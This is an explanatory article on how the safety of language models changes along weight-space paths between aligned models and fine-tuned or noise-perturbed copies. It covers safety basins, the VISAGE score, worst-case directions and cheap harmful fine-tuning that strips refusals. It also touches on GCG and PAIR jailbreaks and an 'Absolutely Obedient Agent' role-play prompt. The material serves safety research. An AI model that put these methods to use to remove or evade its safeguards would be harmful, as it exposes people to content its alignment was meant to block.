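# Safety along linear interpolation paths between aligned and fine-tuned language models

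## Language models as points in weight space, and the line between two of them

Linear interpolation between two language models means averaging their weights, in any chosen proportion, to make a third model that also runs. People do this to combine the models' strengths or to study what changes between them. In AI safety research, the pair is usually a chat model that refuses harmful requests and a further-trained copy that refuses few or none. Researchers can run the same test on any mixture along the line between the two to see whether refusal gives way to compliance gradually or all at once.

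### Weights, alignment and fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. The architecture fixes the number of weights and where each one enters the calculation, and training sets their values. Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has about seven billion weights. Listed in a fixed order, their values are the coordinates of a point in a space of about seven billion dimensions. Changing the weights moves the model to a different point.

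Developers train such a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a model that continues text fluently and has no particular habit of refusing. Alignment training follows, typically by imitation of good example answers and by rewards for answers that people prefer. It moves the weights to a point where the model follows instructions and declines harmful ones: the aligned model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, which may be as innocent as maths problems or may consist of harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ to the aligned weights θ that minimises

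−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a user's message in the training data, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it (the system prompt) and aᵢ the answer that the model should learn to give. No term in the sum rewards the refusal of a harmful request, unless the new data happen to contain such refusals. Whatever becomes of the model's safety is a side effect of Δθ.

The fine-tuned copy has the same architecture as the original, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and anyone with both files can subtract or average them weight by weight. The average is much more likely to work as a language model if the two networks share a starting point. Networks that started from different random values can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated numbers. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation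 In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and concluded that the shared pre-trained starting point was crucial for the averages to work well.

### The interpolation formula

For an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy, the weights at a point on the line are

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_aligned + α θ_tuned.

The interpolation coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned model in the mixture, so α = 0 gives the aligned model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Collecting the terms in α gives an equivalent form,

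θ(α) = θ_aligned + α (θ_tuned − θ_aligned),

which is often the handier one. The bracket is the weight difference, and the formula amounts to starting at the aligned model and adding a fraction α of everything that fine-tuning changed.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and multiplies its input by the first, then multiplies the result by the second, as a network with two one-unit layers would. If the aligned weights are (2, −1) and the fine-tuned weights are (4, 1), the weight difference is (2, 2). For an input of 1, the models along the line are as follows.

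| α | Weights | Output of the mixed model | Same mixture of the two models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | (2.5, −0.5) | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | (5, 2) | 10 | 7 |

The output does not change linearly with α, even though the weights do. With just two linear layers, the output is already a quadratic function of α, and a real network has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them. Researchers therefore can't infer how a model halfway between two others will behave from the behaviour of those two, and have to build it and run it.

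The last row of the table lies beyond the fine-tuned model. The formula allows α to fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Values above 1 extrapolate, exaggerating the change made by fine-tuning, and values below 0 move the weights in the opposite direction. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call the weight difference a task vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 0.8%. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) instead uses values above 1, continuing the line from a model before preference training past the aligned model in the hope of reaching a better-aligned one. Its coefficient measures only the distance beyond the aligned checkpoint, so its 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.5 here.

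Many people who fine-tune a model never alter the full set of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r far smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only B and A, which make up the LoRA adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. After training, BA is the difference between the two models' weights, and W₀ + αBA is a point on the line between them. (Hu and colleagues also use α for a fixed constant of their method, which is unrelated to the interpolation coefficient.) Moving along the line therefore requires only multiplying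 BA by a different α. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) does this with finished adapters, testing each at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trained strength with no further training.

The multiplication has to apply to the product BA. Halving B and halving A gives a quarter of BA, which puts the model at α = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Averaging the factors of two different adapters goes wrong in another way, since

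½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

and the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ belong to neither adapter. With the toy numbers as factors, 2 × −1 and 4 × 1 average to 1, while the averaged factors multiply to 0. The mistake matters in federated learning, where many participants train adapters on their own data and a server combines them; according to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds from round to round. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), which proposes a method for merging adapters, takes the full matrix that an adapter constructs as its task vector, and so avoids the problem.

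### Endpoints, direction and distance

Results in this field look contradictory if one ignores differences between the experiments, such as which two models are the endpoints. The line from a pre-trained model to its aligned version differs from the line between the aligned version and a harmfully fine-tuned copy, even though the aligned model is on both.

Experimenters can also choose a direction without a second model. They can draw a random one, with each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution, or use optimisation to search for the one that does the most damage. A weight difference is the direction in which training changed the weights, and how close it is to a random direction or the most damaging one depends on the training data.

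The distance that α = 1 stands for differs between pairs of models. In the toy example the whole path has length √8, or about 2.8, but a light fine-tune may move a model very little and a heavy one a long way. Plots along random directions can use a different scale again. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scale each layer of a random direction to the size of the same layer in the model. On their random plots 0.1 is a change a tenth as large as the weights themselves, whereas on a line between two models it is a tenth of the way across, usually a much smaller step. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, make distances comparable by stretching every weight difference to the typical length of a Gaussian random vector. The same α then means the same distance along random, worst-case and fine-tuning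 directions, so any remaining contrast between them comes from direction alone, but α = 1 no longer marks the fine-tuned model.

### How studies score harmfulness

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test prompts that a model does not refuse or answers harmfully. Most weight-space experiments involve no attack in the ordinary sense. Researchers ask the model for something harmful, and it may comply because its weights have been altered. Whether a response counts as a success depends on who or what judges it.

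The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and a response that contains none of them counts as a success. Peng and colleagues chose this method for its speed and applied it to the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests. The method errs in both directions. When they ran the pre-trained Llama-2 in the chat model's format, it often repeated the system prompt, and the keyword detector counted the repetition as a refusal. A model so damaged that it produced gibberish would presumably count as compliant, which is a risk when adding noise to weights.

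A judge model is a second language model that grades each response against written instructions. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 and reported the average grade and the share of responses graded 5. A classifier is a model trained only to label text as harmful, and Meta's Llama Guard is the common choice. A classifier uses the categories in its training data, so it may have no label for misinformation, for example.

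Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that test models with hostile prompts. Classifiers appeared in 39 of them, judge models in 35, refusal phrases in 14 and human annotators in 13, often in combination. They then gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses to a fairly weak attack. All eight counted 918 responses as failed attacks and 10 as successful, and they disagreed on the other 112. Their attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4 to 5%. The cutoff can matter as much as the judge. On one set of 1-to-5 grades, counting 3 and above as a success gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger discrepancy, from a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals) against two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave success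 rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

The two ends of a plot of ASR against α are therefore more reliable than the middle. When Wan and colleagues switched to a very strong attack, ASR rose enormously under every evaluator, and the choice of evaluator is unlikely to hide a rise from near 0% to near 100%. But the exact α at which the rise begins, and how steep it looks at first, could well change with the scoring method.

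### Why small changes seem both harmless and ruinous

Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights of several aligned models barely affected their safety. They named the region around each model where this holds the safety basin. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, and fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data weakened refusals too. Peng and colleagues note that the ease of such fine-tuning "may imply the aligned model is a cusp", a sharp point where safety falls in every direction. This conflicts with the flat region they found.

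A small random step in weight space should have little effect on refusal if refusal is sensitive to movement in only d of the model's n dimensions. On average, a fraction d/n of the step's squared length lies in those dimensions. With a thousand sensitive dimensions out of seven billion, that is one part in seven million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for small random steps in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They present it as a paradox because fine-tuning on maths problems still reduces safety, though there is no obvious reason for it to affect the sensitive dimensions more than a random step would.

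Direction must therefore explain much of the effect. In Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the fine-tuned model produced toxic text 57% of the time, while a control with a random weight change of the same magnitude stayed at the original rate of 4.8%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) splits the damage from harmless fine-tuning into two factors, which are how sharply refusal responds along its most sensitive directions and how far fine-tuning moves the model along them. These factors explain how a short move can do great harm, but not what the models between the start and the end of the move are like.

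### A slope or a cliff

ASR may climb steadily with α, so that a model a third of the way along has lost about a third of its safety. Or it may stay near its starting value up to some α and then rise sharply over a short range of α.

Whether safety changes gradually or abruptly along the path matters in practice to anyone who averages models. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) interpolates between an original model and a copy with extra safety training. To protect general ability, the researchers raised the safety-trained copy's share only as far as accuracy on a common-sense test stayed within 0.05 of the original. The resulting shares were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three models. If safety rises steadily along the path, a share of 0.2 gives about a fifth of the added safety. If it rises abruptly, the same share may give all of it or none, and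 the accuracy test used to set the share doesn't show which. The same issue applies to adjustable safety adapters. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) proposes that a provider could turn one up in the middle of a suspicious conversation, which is useful only if a bit more strength gives a bit more protection. When the paper tested a range of strengths, it found a well-behaved trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

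The shape of the safety curve also determines how many values of α need testing. If safety changes gradually along the path, a few values are enough, because the points between them can be estimated from their neighbours. If it drops abruptly, a sweep in quarter steps, like the one in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, would locate the drop only to within a quarter of the path.

If safety declined gradually as the weights changed, light fine-tuning would reduce it only slightly, and a developer could see the loss grow from one test to the next. Tests are much less informative if safety stays flat and then drops sharply. A model in the middle of the flat region gets the same score as one near the edge, so a developer could run several harmless updates in a row, see no loss after any of them, and lose most refusals with the next. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based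 Sample Selection* (2026) takes this view, contrasting capability loss, which is typically gradual and recoverable, with safety loss, which can be sudden. However, it bases this contrast on the safety basin, whose shape comes largely from measurements along random directions, which fine-tuning does not follow.

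## What random changes to the weights do to safety

Peng and colleagues found the safety basin by adding random noise to the weights of four open chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which is built on the pre-trained weights of Llama 2. For each model, they drew a random direction and tested 20 points along it, on both sides of the original weights. At each point, they used the list of refusal phrases to score the model's answers to 80 AdvBench requests. They also drew pairs of directions and tested a 20-by-20 grid of models on the plane that each pair defines, which takes 32,000 responses per grid.

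Near the centre, all four models stayed about as safe as the original. Further out they lost that safety completely, and the change was "as steep as a step function". The drop may not be literally vertical, because the twenty points between −0.5 and 0.5 lie about 0.05 apart, and a decline over a shorter distance would look the same.

Peng and colleagues also found a basin in Llama-2-7B-chat when they changed the test. They replaced the refusal phrases with a classifier, Llama Guard 2, and then replaced AdvBench with POSE, a set of requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Each combination gave a basin, and Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider one than the 7B model.

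*AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, defines the basin formally. Given two random directions and a maximum distance along each, the basin is the set of points within those limits at which a harmfulness score such as ASR is at or below a chosen threshold. The flat floor and steep edge are experimental findings, not part of the definition. If the edge is steep, the choice of threshold hardly affects the basin's size, but on a gentle slope a threshold of 50% would give a much larger basin than one of 10%. *AsFT* also tested non-random directions and found that the basin's size depends on direction.

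### How large a random step is

Adding 0.01 to a weight is trivial if the weight is 3 and a serious change if it is 0.02. Layers of a network differ in the typical size of their weights, so noise of one fixed size would hit some layers much harder than others. Peng and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the random direction separately in each layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖.

Here dᵢ is the part of the Gaussian draw for layer i, θᵢ is the layer's original weights, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing dᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖ gives it a norm of 1, and multiplying the result by ‖θᵢ‖ gives it the same norm as the layer's original weights.

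Suppose a layer has two weights, (3, 4), with a norm of 5, and the random draw is (1, −2). Rescaling the draw to a norm of 5 gives a direction of about (2.24, −4.47). A step of 0.1 in that direction changes the weights to (3.22, 3.55). If the weights had been (0.03, 0.04), the same draw and step would have given (0.0322, 0.0355), the same change in proportion.

The rescaling also removes a misleading effect caused by scale invariance. In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes no outputs. Without the rescaling, noise of a fixed size would then do less damage in the enlarged layer and more in the shrunken one, so a plot would show a different landscape for the same function.

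A step of 0.5 adds noise to each layer with half the norm of that layer's weights. In a layer with millions of weights, a random change is almost exactly perpendicular to the existing weights, so by Pythagoras the norm grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, and noise makes up a fifth of the new squared norm. This changes the weights far more than light fine-tuning usually does. The scans stop at 0.5 because the models no longer work beyond it.

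In sample responses, the original Llama-2-7B-chat solved a simple arithmetic problem about a company's spending and refused to write a tutorial on making and spreading computer viruses. At a perturbation of −0.25, it still solved the problem but began writing the tutorial. At 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but failed the arithmetic problem, responding that necessary information was missing. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced strings of disconnected words for both prompts.

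Refusal-phrase scoring counts such gibberish as compliance, so the outer parts of the plots mix it with harmful answers. To check how much of the unsafe region gibberish could explain, Peng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when text is fluent, on 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity stayed low until the step exceeded about 0.4 in either direction. At least in the direction they plotted, then, noise can remove refusal while leaving the model fluent, as it does between the edge of the basin and 0.4.

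### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". Along one random direction it is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], for α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to S(α) < S_max,

where S is the harmfulness score and S_max its highest possible value. With ASR as the score, S_max is 100, and VISAGE is the average gap between 100 and the measured ASR. (α here is the size of the random step, since there is no second model to interpolate towards.) A higher VISAGE means a safer neighbourhood. They tried eight directions on Llama-2-7B-chat, found that the average over three was already close to the average over all eight, and used three from then on.

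| Model | VISAGE, single directions | VISAGE, pairs of directions | ASR of the original model, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.40 | 77.83 | 0.38% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 73.26 | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 68.87 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 64.45 | 2.5% |

Llama 3 has no default system prompt, so its scores come from runs with Llama 2's. The scores for pairs are lower, probably because a random point in a square is on average further from the centre than a random point on a line. The models rank in the same order in both columns.

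The condition S(α) < S_max excludes every point where ASR is exactly 100. Suppose a model's ASR is 0 out to a distance of 0.1 and 100 everywhere beyond. Only the points within 0.1 count, so the model scores a perfect 100, the same as a model whose ASR stays at 0 out to 0.4. But if the first model's ASR beyond 0.1 were 99 instead of 100, those points would count and its score would drop to about 21. VISAGE therefore measures the depth of a basin and can miss its width, even though width seems the more natural measure of how far a model can move before it becomes unsafe. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a further measure.

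Excluding incoherent models probably affects the published scores. Steps beyond 0.4 on either side make up a fifth of the range. If the incoherent models there all had an ASR of 100 and were all included, no score could exceed 80, but Llama 2's is 85.32.

### Whether VISAGE predicts fine-tuning risk

Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to estimate in advance how much safety a model will lose when fine-tuned. A developer could use the score to choose a base model without guessing what data customers will fine-tune it on. They tested this on two of the four models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, by fine-tuning them on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples.

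| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-chat, ASR | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 1.3 |

These figures are for all 520 AdvBench prompts. Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower ASR in every row, as the claim requires. But with only two models, an uninformative score would get the order right half the time. Ordinary ASR before fine-tuning also gets it right, so the comparison doesn't show that scanning the neighbourhood adds anything. The fine-tuning experiment did not include Llama 3, which would have been a better test because VISAGE ranks it above Llama 2 while ordinary ASR ranks it slightly below.

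The gaps are also small compared with the variation that chance causes in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on groups of five models that had the same starting weights, data and settings and differed only in the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights, fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset called Dolly, had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, a spread of nine points. The spread could well be smaller in the VISAGE comparison, which used a different model, data and benchmark, but gaps of one to four points between single training runs are weak evidence.

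Vicuna-7B-v1.5 also has two different VISAGE scores, 73.26 in the table of fine-tuning results and 77.37 in the table of system prompts. The first is also Llama 2's score for pairs of directions, so it looks like a copying error. Vicuna ranks below Llama 2 with either number, so the discrepancy doesn't affect whether that ranking is justified.

### The same weights with different system prompts

Peng and colleagues repeated the scans with each model's default system prompt, with no system prompt, and with a role-play prompt that told the model it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". They also tried Llama 2's default prompt on the other models and, for Mistral, a safety prompt that other researchers had optimised for it. The table gives the VISAGE scores.

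| Model | Default | Llama 2's prompt | Optimised prompt | Role-play | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | – | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 90.40 | – | 78.40 | 81.10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 86.24 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.53 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | – | 77.13 | 56.13 |
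| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | – | 81.61 | 73.56 |

Removing the prompt before the request lowers Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's score from 74.11 to 20.78, a much larger difference than any between the four models in the main comparison. Both scans use the same weights, so a safety basin depends on both the weights and the prompt, and for this model most of the depth comes from the prompt. Llama 2 loses less than five points without its prompt, so much more of its refusal behaviour must be in the weights.

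The role-play prompt did less damage than removing the prompt for every model except Llama 3, and it slightly raised the scores of Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Llama 2's prompt improves safety compared with no prompt, but compared with the models' own default prompts, it lowers the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 by more than eight points and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 by almost two. Peng and colleagues' conclusion that it "universally enhances safety across models" therefore holds only in comparison with no prompt. The optimised prompt also lowers the newer Mistral's score.

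Part of the prompt effect could come from the scoring. It might count a noisy model as refusing when the model is only repeating its system prompt, as happened with the pre-trained Llama 2, and a long prompt about harmful content gives the model more text to repeat.

Without a system prompt, Vicuna's curve had a different shape, with a local peak in ASR at the original model and safer models on both sides. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's training rarely included conversations without a system prompt, so it had not made the weights particularly safe for that case. A small random change could then make the model safer by chance. Training evidently puts a model at the centre of a basin for the kinds of input it covers.

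### Jailbreak prompts under noise

Jailbreaks gave a similar result. Peng and colleagues tested prompts that two attack methods, GCG and PAIR, had produced for JailbreakBench, a public collection. GCG uses optimisation to find a string of characters that makes a particular model comply, while PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request until the target model complies. The collection had only six prompts that worked against Llama-2-7B-chat, and four of them worked when the researchers tried them, for an ASR of 66.67%. Some slightly perturbed models had a much lower ASR than the original. Jailbreaks against Vicuna were also sensitive to noise.

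This makes sense for prompts selected because they worked against one exact set of weights, since almost any change to the weights makes those prompts less effective. The result suggests adding a little noise to the weights before each response as a defence. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by optimising a prompt against many noisy copies at once.

The test is too small to show how well the defence would work, since with six prompts, one changed response moves ASR by 17 points. It does show that the flat floor of the basin is specific to plain harmful requests. For a prompt near the limit of what the model will refuse, a small step in a random direction can change whether it refuses.

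### Newer models and larger ones

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran random-direction scans on newer Llama, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen models in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. This is an earlier title of the *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.

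They found safety basins again, so the basins are not limited to the 2023 and 2024 models in the first study. Mistral's basin was smaller than Llama's or Qwen's. Peng and colleagues had also ranked their Mistral model below both Llama models, but they compared basin depth and used a different Mistral release, so the two results agree only loosely.

The two groups agree more closely on the effect of model size. Peng and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 2, while Chen and colleagues describe a general trend in which resistance to random noise increases steadily with size. The basin may even result from scale, since the conference version describes basins emerging as models grow. If the trend continues, the largest current models should tolerate more random noise than any of the models in these plots.

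The width of these basins is less clear. Chen and colleagues give the noise as a standard deviation, σ, and different parts of the paper use values of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. In one table, performance on coding tasks falls to zero by 0.006. Converting σ to the other study's scale also requires knowing the size of the weights. In a layer whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, a σ of 0.003 corresponds to a relative step of 0.15, and a σ of 0.03 to a step of 1.5, three times the largest step in the earlier scans. A model would probably not work after a step that large, so the three values can't all describe the edge of the same kind of basin.

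### Is the flat region peculiar to safety?

The two studies agree that safety has a basin but disagree about whether other capabilities do. Peng and colleagues find that safety is lost in a step, while capability performance "peaks at the origin and gradually declines". They take this as confirmation that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues also find basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In their account, pre-training creates a large basin of basic capability, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills, including safety.

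If the first view is right, refusal depends on the weights in an unusual way, and safety should change suddenly where other behaviour changes smoothly. On the second view, most of a language model's behaviours, including refusal, tolerate some noise in the weights and then fail.

The evidence for gradual decline is limited to one random direction on Llama-2-7B-chat and three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, high-school US history and US foreign policy. The published curves don't all peak at the origin. Abstract algebra has a peak at 0.2, and foreign policy is slightly better at 0.15 than with no noise. Moving the weights by a fifth of their length in a random direction is unlikely to improve a model's algebra, so these bumps look like sampling error, which is large on a short exam. The range of scores is also narrow. The conference slides of Peng and colleagues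 show accuracies between 20% and 60%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A score that starts not far above guessing has little room to show a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the earlier study scored models. They say it used log-likelihood benchmarks, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of having it write its own, and these probabilities can change smoothly while the written answer stays the same. The slides, however, label the measure as accuracy, with five worked examples in each prompt. Both descriptions may be correct, because multiple-choice tests often count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. But accuracy marks each answer right or wrong, so smooth changes in probability are only part of an explanation.

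Differences between the questions could explain the rest. Suppose a model prefers the right option by a wide margin on some exam questions and by a narrow one on others. As noise increases, the narrow-margin answers change first, so the average score declines gradually even though each answer changes abruptly. AdvBench requests are mostly blatant and fairly similar. If a chat model refuses all of them by a wide margin, ASR stays flat until the noise is large enough to overcome that margin, and then most of the refusals disappear at about the same noise level. A stronger model with wide margins on the exam would have a flat region there too, which fits the basins in the newer models. This explanation doesn't require safety to have any special property, but it is a conjecture, because neither study measured the margins on both kinds of task.

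The spacing of the sampled distances also affects how a basin looks. On a plot with points 0.05 apart, a capability basin that ends at 0.05 would look like a peak with slopes on either side, while finer steps could reveal its flat top. If nested basins have different widths, plotting them all at the same coarse spacing would make the narrow ones look like peaks.

The perplexity measurements of Peng and colleagues also suggest that safety is not the only ability with a basin. Fluency on Llama-2-7B-chat stayed good out to about 0.4 and then collapsed, so it has a basin too, and a wider one than safety. Overall, the second view has better support. Safety seems to differ from other abilities more in how much noise it withstands than in the shape of its decline. A scan of mathematics, coding and safety on one model, with the same directions, the same layer-wise rescaling and closely spaced points,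 would test this directly.

### What a sample of directions can prove

Nobody can test every direction in a space of billions of dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore claim, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions form a basin. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion.

As in quality control, a random sample can be used to put a lower bound on the proportion of directions that form a basin. Each direction is drawn independently from the Gaussian distribution and scanned to see whether it forms a basin by a fixed criterion. If a proportion p of all directions would pass, the chance that n sampled directions all pass is pⁿ. When all n do pass, one can rule out any p for which pⁿ is below the chosen error rate.

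If p = 0.9, the chance of 44 passes in a row is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01, so 44 passes with no failures are enough for 99% confidence that p is above 90%. Chen and colleagues use the two-sided form of the method, which sets both an upper and a lower limit and splits the 0.01 between them. The condition becomes pⁿ = 0.005, and the number of passes needed rises to 51. By the same formula, if all eight directions in the earlier test of VISAGE formed a basin, they would support only the claim that more than about half of directions do.

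The appendix on the test gives n as 100,000, far more than a 90% claim requires. If all 100,000 directions had passed, the lower limit would be above 99.99%, and the 90% claim would still hold if about 9,700 had failed. Scanning that many directions, with several models to test on each, would also take an enormous amount of work, so n may not be the number of directions scanned. The 90% claim is modest and quite believable, given how similar the curves along different random directions look.

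The 90% figure applies only to directions drawn from the Gaussian distribution. The test gives no probability that a direction is safe if someone chose it or training produced it. Even with a result of 99.99%, dangerous directions could still exist, and optimisation can find them directly.

Sampling more random directions does not help, because in so many dimensions they almost never resemble the direction of a particular fine-tuning run. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. In a space of seven billion dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.00001, and the chance that it reaches 0.001 is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A sample of 100,000 directions, or of a trillion, will almost certainly contain none that align that closely with the fine-tuning direction.

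A model could pass random scans even if it stopped refusing when its weights moved by a thousandth of their length along one particular line. A random step of 0.5 times the weights' length would move the model only about six millionths of that length along the line. Unless the noise did other harm, the model would pass every random scan out to 0.5, and the plots would show a wide, flat basin. The training data determine the direction of fine-tuning, and according to *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, harmful fine-tuning moves along directions that are close to the worst.

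## How far safety lasts in the direction of fine-tuning

To compare fine-tuning with random noise at equal distances, Chen and colleagues rescale the weight difference to the typical length of a Gaussian random vector:

δ = √n · (θ_tuned − θ_aligned) / ‖θ_tuned − θ_aligned‖.

Chen and colleagues test the model θ_aligned + sδ at a range of step sizes s, where δ has length √n and n is the number of weights. With seven billion weights, √n is about 83,700, so a step of s = 0.001 moves the weights a distance of about 84, whatever the direction of δ.

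### Three fine-tuning runs on one model

Chen and colleagues tested the aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B. They measured its safety on AdvBench, its maths on school word problems, its coding on short programming tasks and its general knowledge on MMLU. They then compared three models fine-tuned on data that should differ in how disruptive it is.

The first direction was toward Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official further-trained version chosen to represent training on data similar to the original data. In that direction, the curves resembled those for random noise, and safety held over the same range before it collapsed.

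They made the second by training for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers not designed to be harmful. The safe range in this direction was narrower than for random noise, and safety dropped more abruptly at its edge.

The third direction came from ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data. Safety collapsed very quickly because the model had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". The model kept its maths, coding and general knowledge abilities, much as it did under random noise. The training data and the safety test both came from AdvBench, so the drop may be steeper than it would be on unfamiliar requests.

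The paper's claim that harmful fine-tuning moves in nearly worst-case directions therefore fits the safety curve but not the other three. A direction that is nearly the worst possible for refusal can harm arithmetic no more than noise does.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split in a test related to emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They took two sets of programming answers, one with hidden security flaws and one without, and calculated the direction in which fine-tuning on each would initially move Qwen2.5-7B's weights. The safe range was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code, although neither set contains the kind of request that AdvBench tests. The model retained its general knowledge equally well in both directions. This is consistent with a model becoming harmful while remaining competent, but it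 doesn't explain why flawed code should move the weights in a direction that affects refusal.

### The most damaging direction

To find the worst-case direction, Chen and colleagues search for the δ that maximises the loss L of a given ability at a given step size:

δ_worst = arg max L(θ_aligned + sδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = n.

They improve δ by gradient steps and bring it back to the permitted length after each one. For the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, every ability had already reached its worst value at the smallest step plotted, so the curves overlap completely. The optimiser may miss the worst direction, in which case an even more damaging one exists.

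Chen and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model fail, even though most random changes of the same size are harmless. With billions of weights to adjust, an optimiser can make many small changes whose effects on the output add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

The plot gives only an upper limit on how far the model can move before it fails. The published scores for random directions were taken at points 0.0005 apart. If the worst-case plot has the same spacing, its first point is a distance of about 42 from the aligned model, and the model could fail anywhere before that point.

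### How far the fine-tuned models moved

Rescaling removes information about how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights, but Chen and colleagues list those distances separately. They give the random basin a size of 250.99, which is √n times a noise level of 0.003 per weight, where n is the number of weights.

| Model compared with the aligned Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Share of the random basin's size |
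|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Pre-trained base model | 25.98 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 | 61% |
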